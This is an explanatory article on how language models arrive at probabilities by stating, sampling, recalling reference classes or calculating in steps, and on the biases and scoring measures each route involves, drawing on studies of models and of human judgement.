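# How the way a language model arrives at a probability affects its biases

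## Four ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, and people often ask them for probabilities, such as the chance of a recession, of a side effect from a drug, or that the chatbot's last answer was right. A model can arrive at such a number by several *routes*. It can write a percentage outright, answer the same question many times so that someone can count the answers, recall similar cases and start from their frequency, or work the number out in steps. Different routes often give different numbers for the same question. Each route may have its own bias, meaning a tendency to err in one direction, or all of them may pass on the errors of a single underlying estimate.

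### One question, four prompts

Suppose the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport, in central France, was 8°C on 8 December, and we want the probability that 15 December will be warmer. A similar question appears in ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions from that benchmark. Three of the prompts below follow patterns used in that paper: a plain request, a request for the base rate first, and a request for step-by-step work. The outputs and the weather figures in them are invented for illustration.

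| Route | Prompt added to the question | Invented output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating | Give the probability as a percentage and nothing else. | 35% | 35% |
| Sampling | Answer Yes or No and nothing else. (20 separate calls) | "No" 19 times, "Yes" once | 5% |
| Recalling similar cases | How often have similar events happened? Start from that frequency and adjust it for this case. | The 15th is warmer than the 8th in about half of all years. This year the 8th was mild, so the chance is lower: 30%. | 30% |
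| Calculating in steps | Work through the estimate step by step, then give a percentage. | Mid-December days average 4°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C. To beat 8°C, the 15th must be more than one standard deviation above average. On a bell curve that happens 16% of the time. | 16% |

The 35% is a stated probability, which much of the literature calls "verbalized". The term comes from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state probabilities for its answers. The 5% is a sampled frequency, the 30% came from a reference-class prompt, and the 16% came from a stepwise calculation.

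Three of the four routes end with the model writing a number, so any habit in how models write numbers can affect all three. Such habits are strong. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence each time. The model used only eight different values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Sampling avoids this habit but is also coarse, since twenty calls can only give a multiple of 5%.

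### From next-token scores to a count of answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, which Grover (2026), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

A program then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the program uses the network's learned distribution unchanged. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Temperatures between 0 and 1 raise the probability of the most likely token and lower the combined probability of the rest. For example, if "Yes" has probability 0.70 and "No" 0.30 at temperature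 1, "Yes" rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5.

The token probability is the probability the network assigns to a token, which one can read directly without sampling. For a one-token answer at temperature 1, a sampled frequency approaches the same value. If the network gives "Yes" a probability $p$, each new call with the same prompt independently returns "Yes" with probability $p$, so by the law of large numbers the share of "Yes" among $n$ calls approaches $p$ as $n$ grows. The typical error after $n$ calls is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$, that is 14 percentage points after ten calls and 3 points after 200. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues relied on this convergence when they used ten samples per question to estimate the probabilities of commercial models that did not disclose them.

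An answer's token probability can easily differ from how often the model gives that answer over repeated calls. Some systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which changes the frequencies. The probability of a longer answer is spread over many wordings, so no single string has much of it. When a model writes out reasoning before its answer, the reasoning differs from call to call. Counting answers over many calls averages over these different lines of reasoning, while a token probability read at the end of one call reflects only the reasoning in that call.

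Studies of multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties, because the answer is one letter. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) read the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to sum to 1 and took the largest as the model's confidence. For their sampled measure, they called the model ten times and took the share of calls that gave the most common answer. Neither measure can fall much below 25% when there are four options, but the percentages that models wrote sometimes did, which suggests that writing a confidence is a different task from choosing a letter.

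Outside researchers often can't get a model's token probabilities or set its temperature. Merdjanovska and Rücklé's team at Amazon and Berlin's Humboldt University listed the interfaces of OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among those that return no token probabilities. Availability varies by model, though. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer posted an error message that token probabilities were unavailable for reasoning models, but also reported getting some from GPT-5.1. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had to sample Claude Sonnet 5 at the provider's default temperature because the interface rejected any explicit setting. The frequency of an answer in such samples need not approach its token probability at temperature 1.

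Post-training also affects token probabilities. After its first training, on a very large body of text, a network just continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by showing it instructions with good responses and often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Tian and colleagues point out that such rewards push probability towards the preferred answer, whereas a faithful sampler would have to match how often each possible answer occurs. The token probability of "Yes" in a chatbot therefore reflects the answers rewarded in post-training as well as what the text it first learned from implies.

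### What the probability is about

A percentage from a model can refer to any of four things:

- whether the model's own answer is correct, as when it names a capital city and adds "90% sure";
- whether an event will happen, such as a warmer 15 December;
- how common something is in a population, such as the share of households with a dog;
- the outcome of a random process whose odds the prompt gives, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

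A single reply can contain probabilities that describe different things. If a model writes that 30% of households own a dog and that it is 90% confident in the figure, the 30% describes households and the 90% describes its confidence in the answer. Researchers can easily confuse these targets too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier test that compared stated probabilities for items such as countries and programming languages with how often each item occurs in a body of text. That test measures how well a model estimates relative frequency, and a model could do well on it while giving poor probabilities for events.

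In the weather question, the model stated a 35% chance of a warmer day. When the sampling prompt asked for Yes or No, it answered "Yes" 5% of the time. This difference does not by itself show that either number is biased. If the chance of a warmer day is 35%, "No" is the better answer on every call, so a model that always picks the better answer would have a sampled frequency of zero.

Token probability and stated confidence can differ even more when a question has several right answers. One of Lin, Hilton and Evans's test questions asks for any prime number below 208, and there are 46 of them. A model that picked among them evenly would give each one about 2% of the time and would always be right, so a token probability of 0.02 and a stated confidence of 100% could both be accurate. Lin and colleagues explain that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, while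 a person who says "probably" is expressing uncertainty about the claim itself. They also showed that appending "True/false:" to the model's answer and reading the probability of "True" gives a token probability for whether the answer is correct.

This is one reason to distinguish reading a model's probabilities directly from asking the model about them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats these as separate methods. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to words and sentences with its answers to prompts asking it to judge the same words and sentences.

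The excuse available in the weather case does not apply when the prompt supplies the odds and asks for a random draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to produce outcome A with probability 0.7 and outcome B with probability 0.3. It gave A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the distribution correctly in a single call. Always choosing the likelier outcome makes sense when the task is to give a best guess, but not when it is to make a random draw. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest comparing the distribution the model produces with the one it should match in every case, and counting only a mismatch as an error.

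### Scoring ten forecasts

Once the target is fixed, several scores can measure the error, and each measures a different aspect of it. For example, a model gives five events a probability of 70%, and three of them happen. It gives five other events 30%, and one of them happens.

*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and outcomes. If forecasts are calibrated, about 70% of the things given a 70% probability happen. Here only 60% of them happened, and only 20% of those given 30% did, so the forecasts are too high in both groups.

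*Signed bias* is the average of estimate minus truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An average forecast of 0.50 and an average outcome of 0.40 give a signed bias of +0.10. When the estimate is of a known percentage, such as a population share, the truth is that percentage.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) takes the gap between average forecast and average outcome in each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

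$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{outcome}_b - \text{forecast}_b\bigr|$$

Both gaps are 0.10 and each group holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.10.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. In the 70% group, three events contribute 0.3² each and two contribute 0.7² each, or 1.25 in all. The 30% group contributes 0.85. Dividing the total of 2.10 by ten gives a score of 0.21.

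*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that did not, regardless of the forecasts' exact values. The usual measure, AUROC, compares each event that happened with each one that did not, which here makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The event that happened has the higher forecast in 12 pairs and the lower in 2. The other 10 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

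Different forecasts for the same ten events show what each score misses.

| Forecast for first five / last five | Signed bias | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 50% / 10% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 70% / 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 40% / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same ECE but opposite signed bias. One set of forecasts is ten points too high throughout and the other ten points too low, and signed bias is the only score in the table that distinguishes them. Reporting only ECE is therefore a serious problem when comparing the biases of routes, because it can show two routes to be equally bad when they err in opposite directions. Signed bias misses errors that cancel, as an overestimate and an underestimate do in the third row. The forecasts in the last row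 are calibrated but useless, because they are the same for every event. Tian and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50% confidence, which gives it a perfect ECE.

Comparing ECE with signed bias can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Meyer and colleagues had the model DeepSeek Flash answer trivia questions and then, in a second call, give the probability that each answer was true. Those probabilities averaged 0.776, while 0.909 of the answers were right, a signed bias of −0.133. The ECE was 0.1333. The ECE and the size of the signed bias can match this closely only if the model was underconfident in practically every group of answers.

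Ten forecasts are only enough to illustrate the arithmetic. If five events each have a true chance of 60%, the share that happens will typically differ from 60% by about 22 points by chance, twice the error in the example. Studies need far more questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) argues that which route looks better can still depend on the protocol, the full set of measurement choices from wording to scoring rule.

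### Two rival explanations

Suppose that two routes aim at the same target but give different numbers. The error in each estimate may combine a part that comes from the question, whichever route the model takes, with a part that the route adds. One hypothesis is that most of the error comes from the route. Sampling might exaggerate, recalling cases might skew estimates towards whatever is easiest to recall, and a calculation might use a wrong input. Matching the route to the question would then make estimates more accurate. The rival hypothesis is that every route relies on the same underlying estimate. If the model is wrong about Clermont-Ferrand's winters, that mistake will then affect the percentage, the count, the base rate and the calculation, and only better information or better training will help.

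Papers disagree about whether different ways of getting a probability from a model measure one shared estimate. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a model's written confidence with a finer version, which weights each possible digit by its token probability. They expected the two to correlate because both "measure the same underlying belief". The correlation averaged 0.89, but this is weak support for a shared estimate because both figures come from the same written number. Meyer and colleagues conclude that ways of eliciting confidence are not "interchangeable measurements of one latent quantity". In their study, DeepSeek Flash's ECE was 0.1333 when it judged its answers in a second call and 0.0286 when it wrote its confidence alongside them. Both are stated probabilities, though, so the difference is between two versions of the same method. Another result from the study favours a shared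 estimate, since three further samples all repeated four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Both results are weak evidence because there were so few errors.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) addresses a narrower version of the dispute, about what happens inside the network. On a first-order account, the stated number is read from the token probabilities that produced the answer. On a second-order account, the network separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

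Different numbers alone are not enough to decide between the hypotheses. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turned a token probability of 0.70 into a sampled frequency of 0.84, though both figures came from the same scores. If two routes differ only by a fixed distortion like this, each will have its own signed bias, but they will rank every question in the same order, and a single formula will convert one route's probabilities into the other's. Stronger evidence for route-specific errors would be a route that does well on the questions another route misjudges, after correcting both for their average bias.

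## Why the routes could be expected to err differently

Each of the four routes has at least one mechanism that could push its answers in a particular direction. Most of the ideas about these mechanisms come from research on human judgement. For language models, they are largely predictions, with a little direct evidence.

### Stated numbers and the pull towards 50%

Language models learn to state probabilities from text written by people, who favour certain numbers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked 80 German students to rate their confidence in each of 350 quiz answers. The scale offered 50%, 100% and five ranges in between, and 48% of the ratings were exactly 50% or 100%. A model trained on human writing should also cluster its numbers at a few familiar values, as Qwen3-32B did with its 95%. Clustering is most harmful near the ends of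 the scale. If 5% is the smallest number a model habitually writes, it will give an event with a 0.5% chance ten times its true probability.

A second mechanism pulls numbers towards the middle. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, set out to explain why people's estimates avoid 0% and 100%. On their theory, a person recalls or imagines $N$ cases and counts those in which the event happens, but does not report the raw share. Someone who has seen one throw at a coconut, and one hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit. The person therefore combines the count with a prior, a general belief about which probabilities are likely. With the prior that Zhu and colleagues chose, a symmetric Beta distribution, this amounts to adding $\beta$ imaginary successes and $\beta$ imaginary failures to the count. At $\beta = 1$, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.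 If the person's underlying probability is $\theta$, the estimate averages

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

For $N = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, an event with a true probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 1.5/12, or 12.5%. A 95% event gets 87.5%, and a 50% event stays at 50%. The size of this pull toward 50% depends heavily on $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in a large collection of British English, and from the numbers people attach to those phrases. The best fit was 0.27, which raises the estimate for a 5% event to only 7.3%.

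Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this pull in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. Nobody knew the true probability of most of their events, such as Greece leaving the European Union by 2025, so they tested whether each model's answers were coherent, meaning consistent with one another under the rules of probability. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. Separate prompts asked for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of each without the other, and told the model to reply with a number only. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight sums that probability theory fixes at zero. Two of them are:

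$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B) - P(A \cup B)$$
$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \cap \neg A) - P(A \cup B)$$

Under the Bayesian sampler, every answer contains an extra $\beta/(N+2\beta)$, which is 1/12 in the example above. In $Z_1$ the extras cancel, because two terms are positive and two are negative. In $Z_3$ one extra is left over, so the sum should average 0.083 instead of zero. Sums with two more positive terms than negative ones should average 0.167. These two averages can rise to at most 0.5 and 1, which would happen if a model used no cases and answered 50% to everything.

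All four models showed the predicted pattern, with deviations that depended on the surplus of positive terms. The larger model in each family deviated less, though none was fully coherent. The theory also makes a prediction about repeated answers to the same question, whose variance should be

$$\frac{N}{(N+2\beta)^2}\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

With the same $N$ and $\beta$, the standard deviation is 13 percentage points for a 50% event but 6 for a 5% event. The variance forms an inverted U when plotted against the average answer. Zhu and Griffiths found this shape when they submitted each prompt five times at temperature 1.

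However, both patterns have simpler explanations. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, answering 50% to every question would make the sums deviate in a similar way. So would habitually giving any other number. The inverted U is also weak evidence, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot vary much when their average is close to either end. According to a rival theory, people misread some of the cases they remember, each with a fixed probability $d$. This theory predicts the same averages for single events when $d = \beta/(N+2\beta)$, and the language models' answers did not favour either theory. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler because they think learning to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference, but they offer that link as a conjecture. Their results are much stronger evidence that answers are pulled towards the middle than they are for any explanation of why.

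The pull may also be a feature of quick answers by older models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes Zhu and Griffiths' pairs of events as a toy setting. It also reports that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update on new evidence, but do far better when they can reason first and run code.

### Temperature and the favoured answer

Sampling at a temperature below 1 should err in the opposite direction, toward 0% or 100%. The temperature formula raises the odds of "Yes" against "No" to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them, which is how 0.70 became 0.84. A 5% event has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 361, or 0.3%. The Bayesian sampler would give the same event 12.5%, so the stated probability would be too high and the sampled one too low.

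When a model states a probability, lowering the temperature instead makes it more likely to write its most likely number. A model whose most likely answer is "35%" will give that answer more consistently, without moving towards 0%. Consistent with this, Zhu and Griffiths found that lower temperatures made stated probabilities less variable.

Post-training could make a model favor its likeliest answers more strongly, even at temperature 1. If people tend to prefer the typical answer, each reward raises the odds of something that was already likely. The effect would resemble lowering the temperature, and it could be large. In the test by Jang, Kim and Lee, GPT-4o made 200 identical draws. For a model with faithful 70:30 odds to have a 50% chance of such a run, its temperature would have to fall to about 0.15.

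Reasoning before each answer might also push the count further toward the likelier answer. When people have to predict an outcome that occurs 70% of the time, they often choose it on about 70% of trials, although choosing it every time would be right more often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens because people imagine a single case and answer accordingly. Someone who imagines five cases and goes with the majority would choose the likelier outcome 84% of the time, which is nearly the same rate as sampling at temperature 0.5 would give. A model that weighs several arguments before it writes "Yes" or "No" could do something similar.

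### Cases that come to mind

A reference-class prompt can go wrong if some cases are easier to recall than others. Suppose that 10 of 100 past attempts succeeded. If the model recalls 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, it has 6 successes and 18 failures to count, and its estimate is 25% instead of 10%. Successes are three times as likely to be recalled, so their odds triple from 1:9 to 1:3. If the two recall rates were swapped, the estimate would be 3.6%. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether successes or failures are easier to recall, which varies by subject.

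Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, coined the term "availability heuristic" for judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind. In one study they played people a recording of 39 names. In some versions, 19 of the names belonged to very famous women and 20 to less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. One group of listeners recalled on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. An estimate based on those recalled names would have put the famous group at 59% of the list, when it was 49%. A second group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

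Availability can mislead people even without such a list. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The heuristic usually works, though, because common things are generally easier to recall.

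What a language model can recall depends on what people write about, which differs from what happens. Read the Sequences' *Availability*, an essay on the same heuristic, recounts a 1978 study in which people thought homicide killed more Americans than suicide, when suicide was twice as frequent, and suggests that people talk about murders more. A model trained on text could inherit that imbalance, and models also recall rarely mentioned facts less reliably than often mentioned ones. However, a reference-class prompt does not necessarily make a model assemble cases. If the model retrieves a published suicide rate from its training text, the relative fame of individual deaths has no effect.

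### Errors that multiply

When a model calculates a probability in steps, an error in any input affects the result. If a plan needs five things to go right and each has a 95% chance given the ones before, the plan has a 77% chance. A model that puts each step at 90% will arrive at 59%. Each input is off by five points, but the result is off by 18. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, so the result is much less accurate when the inputs tend to err in the same direction.

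The structure of a calculation can add its own bias. Suppose a flight can be late because of weather, a fault or a missing crew, and that each has a 10% chance and they never overlap. A calculation that leaves out the crew gives a 20% chance of delay instead of 30%. Leaving out ways for a plan to fail makes success look too likely. Treating linked steps as independent also causes errors. Suppose two stages of a project each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, but the second has a 95% chance if the first was on time. The chance that both finish on time is 76%, but multiplying 80% by 80% gives 64%.

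Listing scenarios can shift an estimate even when the list is complete. People give different probabilities to someone being "a lawyer" and being "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", although the descriptions are equivalent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that familiar examples raise the estimate by helping people think of cases, while rare examples lower it by sending people looking for cases that are hard to find. Leaving a calculation unfinished also biases the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 2,250 when the numbers were in descending order and 512 when they were in ascending order. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320, apparently because the students extrapolated from their first few multiplications.

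Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared direct answers with calculations in seven recent models. A typical item gave the model the track records of some news sources and their reports on a claim. One call asked for the probability that the claim was true. Other calls asked how likely a source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if that source was careful or careless. Potash weighted the two answers about the claim by how likely each kind of source was and added them up,

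$$P(\text{careful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{careful}) + P(\text{careless})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{careless})$$

and measured the gap between this sum and the direct answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap ran from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When an artificial problem stated every number, no model's average exceeded 0.055, so arithmetic was rarely the difficulty.

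The worse route differed from model to model. On the items with large gaps, Gemini 3.8 Flash's calculation was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error, and DeepSeek's calculations went wrong mainly in the starting probabilities, such as how likely a source was to be careful. These differences suggest that neither route is better for all models. They also understate the contrast between a quick answer and a calculation, because the models could reason before every reply, so a direct answer may itself have come from a calculation.

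### The same event by four routes

The next table applies one version of each mechanism to events with true probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Route | Assumed error | True 10% | True 50% | True 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating | Bayesian sampler, $N = 10$, $\beta = 1$ | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Recalling similar cases | Successes three times as likely to come to mind | 25% | 75% | 96% |
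| Calculating in steps | Five factors multiplied, each 5% too low | 8% | 39% | 70% |

Stating and sampling both have an average signed bias of zero over the three events, although one pulls estimates towards 50% and the other pushes them away. An experiment has to measure signed bias separately for rare and common events to detect the difference.

Every row also keeps the three events in the right order, so a fixed formula could undo each distortion. Choosing a route to suit the question can therefore help only if the distortions vary from question to question, depending on things like how memorable the successes are or how many scenarios a calculation leaves out.

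### Single answers and totals in people

Psychologists have found that people's bias can change with how they are asked for a probability. In an experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students answered two-choice questions such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They rated their confidence after each answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right. On a set of typical general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. Their estimates of the total were too low, but only by about one answer in 50 on average. Gigerenzer and colleagues called this difference between the two kinds of judgment the confidence-frequency effect.

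They explained it by the information that each question brings to mind. Someone judging which of two German cities is larger may use a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. At the time, if only one of two large West German cities had such a team, it was the larger city in 91% of cases. Someone estimating how many answers they got right thinks of past quizzes instead, and quiz writers like questions on which the usual cues fail. If so, confidence should be accurate on questions that nobody has selected for difficulty, and the estimated totals should be too low. The students also compared 300 pairs of cities drawn at random. Their confidence averaged 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were right, but they underestimated their number of right answers by about nine in 50.

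The pattern recurred in a second experiment, with 97 new students. Many of them estimated that some of the answers they had rated 100% certain were wrong. Most explained that they had been certain each time, but knew that a few such answers would be wrong and could not tell which.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, disputed both the explanation and how widely it applied. They argued that random selection does not remove overconfidence when the questions are hard. On randomly chosen pairs of American states, for example, people judging which had the larger population were 75% confident and 68% accurate. Brenner and colleagues then tested both kinds of judgement using the same evidence. They gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles and asked them to predict answers to questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?" Half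 predicted the answers of one person with the profile and gave their confidence. The other half estimated what percentage of people with that profile had given each answer. The two groups gave almost the same numbers, and both were overconfident, averaging 72.1% when their accuracy was 59.6%.

This is good evidence that asking for a frequency does not in itself cure overconfidence. Different information does help, as in the Stanford experiment, where a separate group guessed how students in general would answer each question, without seeing any profile. Their guesses correlated better with the real answers (0.61 and 0.75 for the two profiles used) than the predictions based on profiles did (0.48 and 0.55).

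For language models, this suggests that asking for a frequency instead of a probability will change little, but a prompt that leads the model to use a relevant base rate could help. The precedent does not extend to sampling, because a student who estimates how many answers were right is still stating a number, while a sampled frequency comes from counting the model's answers.

### The case for one shared error

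The opposite prediction is that all routes will make much the same errors, because the same network, with the same training, produces every answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of them. They think such biases probably enter through human-written training data and human feedback. If the training text makes murder seem more common than it is, the stated percentage, the share of "Yes" answers, the recalled cases and the inputs to a calculation could all overstate its frequency.

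Route-specific distortions would then act on an estimate that was already wrong, which can make a route look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's underlying estimate for a 5% event is 20%. The Bayesian sampler turns that into 25%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 gives 5.9%, which is nearly right only because the sharpening cancels the overestimate. If the model had correctly estimated another 5% event, sampling at the same temperature would give 0.3%.

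Potash's results offer some support for a shared error. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own calculations by an average of only 0.08 in log-odds, but they differed from the truth by 0.34, or about eight percentage points near 50%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 0.12 and 0.38. Because the direct answers were much closer to the calculations than to the truth, most of the error must be common to both. Some of it may have come from the questions. Many described the evidence only in words such as "usually", and a model that reads "usually" as 70% when the test's author meant 80% will be wrong by any route.

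## Stated and sampled probabilities when the distribution is given

A prompt that gives probabilities as numbers avoids the ambiguity of words such as "usually". If the prompt specifies that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the model has nothing to estimate, so any error in its answers must come from how it produces them. Such prompts mainly test sampling, because a model asked to state the probability can repeat it from the prompt.

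### A thousand separate draws

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw one random value from a given distribution, making each request in 1,024 independent calls. The targets included the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability, a number anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bell curve (Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each set of draws, they calculated a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴² for the bell curve, 10⁻¹⁰³ for numbers between 0 and 1, and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the digits. The other three models in this comparison failed just as clearly. Some numbers, such as 7 and 42, came up far too often.

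With 1,024 draws, even a modest bias gives a tiny p-value, so these figures don't show how large the errors were. A second task does. The prompt told the model that it was a security agent with four servers, A to D, that it had to choose one to inspect, and that it should choose each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit it. An attacker who has watched many such choices will go for the server that the agent inspects least. If $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ gets, the attack succeeds with probability

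$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

The agent's best policy is to inspect each server 25% of the time, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C on 70% of calls and server B on 30%, and hardly ever inspected A or D.

Part of the bias comes from the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common answer was "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common answers became "left" and "right", which were now third and fourth.

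The choice and order of words can also affect a model's probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone reaching blindly into a bag of coloured marbles, and read the token probabilities for the colour that came next. They told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text, so a best guess was not a valid answer. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o put 99.7% on red, though the right figure was just over 50%. GPT-4o mini's answer could depend on the colours and their order. When purple came first and white second, it gave purple the higher probability for all 100 combinations of numbers tested. When white came first, it tended to choose whichever colour had more marbles. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, often favoured the second colour.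 Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 chat models did.

### Stating, recognising and producing the same odds

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested whether a model that cannot sample from a distribution can still recognise samples from it. They used a program to generate 100 flips of each of 11 coins, whose probability of a 1 ranged from 0 to 1, and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each set of flips came from a coin with a particular probability. The model was good at rejecting the wrong coins. But when it judged 100 flips of each coin that it had generated itself, one per call, it seldom matched a set to the right coin unless the probability was 0 or 1. It often attributed its own flips to coins with a higher probability of a 1, which suggests that it had produced too many 1s.

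For a finer measurement, Xiao and colleagues used 101 coins, with probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and called the model 100 times for each. They then added up the gaps between the share of 1s and the stated probability across all the coins. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama's total was 25.36, an average error of 25 percentage points per coin. Giving the probabilities of both outcomes halved the total to 12.50. Even a perfect sampler would score about 3, because 100 flips rarely match the odds exactly. No wording worked best for every model. DeepSeek-V3 did best with the prompt that gave only the probability of a 1, which was Llama's worst.

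Jang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stating and sampling. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions and ten prompts. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call, and the other two asked for a description of the whole distribution, either as percentages or as a list of 20 examples. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. With two outcomes, this is the gap between the actual and correct share of either one. The average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the eight sampling prompts and 0.03 for both description prompts. Telling the model about its bias, or showing it 20 correct examples, made little difference.

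The gap also appeared in newer models, though its size varied:

| Model | Error in describing 70:30 odds | Error in drawing from 70:30 odds | Favourite "random" number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.13 | 73, in 11% of calls |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.30 | 42, in 91% of calls |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 47, in every call |

GPT-5.4 varied its answers much better than the other two models, but it too was off by 0.30 or more on some other targets. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models that left a server almost unguarded, is the newest Google model in these experiments. All of these models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

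These experiments are good evidence that sampling adds an error of its own. The prompt gave the correct odds and the models could repeat them, so a mistaken estimate cannot explain the results. Hu and colleagues call this error "probabilistic miscalibration" and distinguish it from misplaced confidence in an answer. A similar gap between stated and sampled probabilities appears when models simulate people's answers to surveys.

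However, the experiments can't show whether stating or sampling works better when the prompt doesn't give the distribution. Here, stating the probability took little more than copying it from the prompt. For next week's weather in Clermont-Ferrand, the model would have to estimate the probability first, and its stated number could be badly wrong. Counting its sampled answers might even be more accurate.

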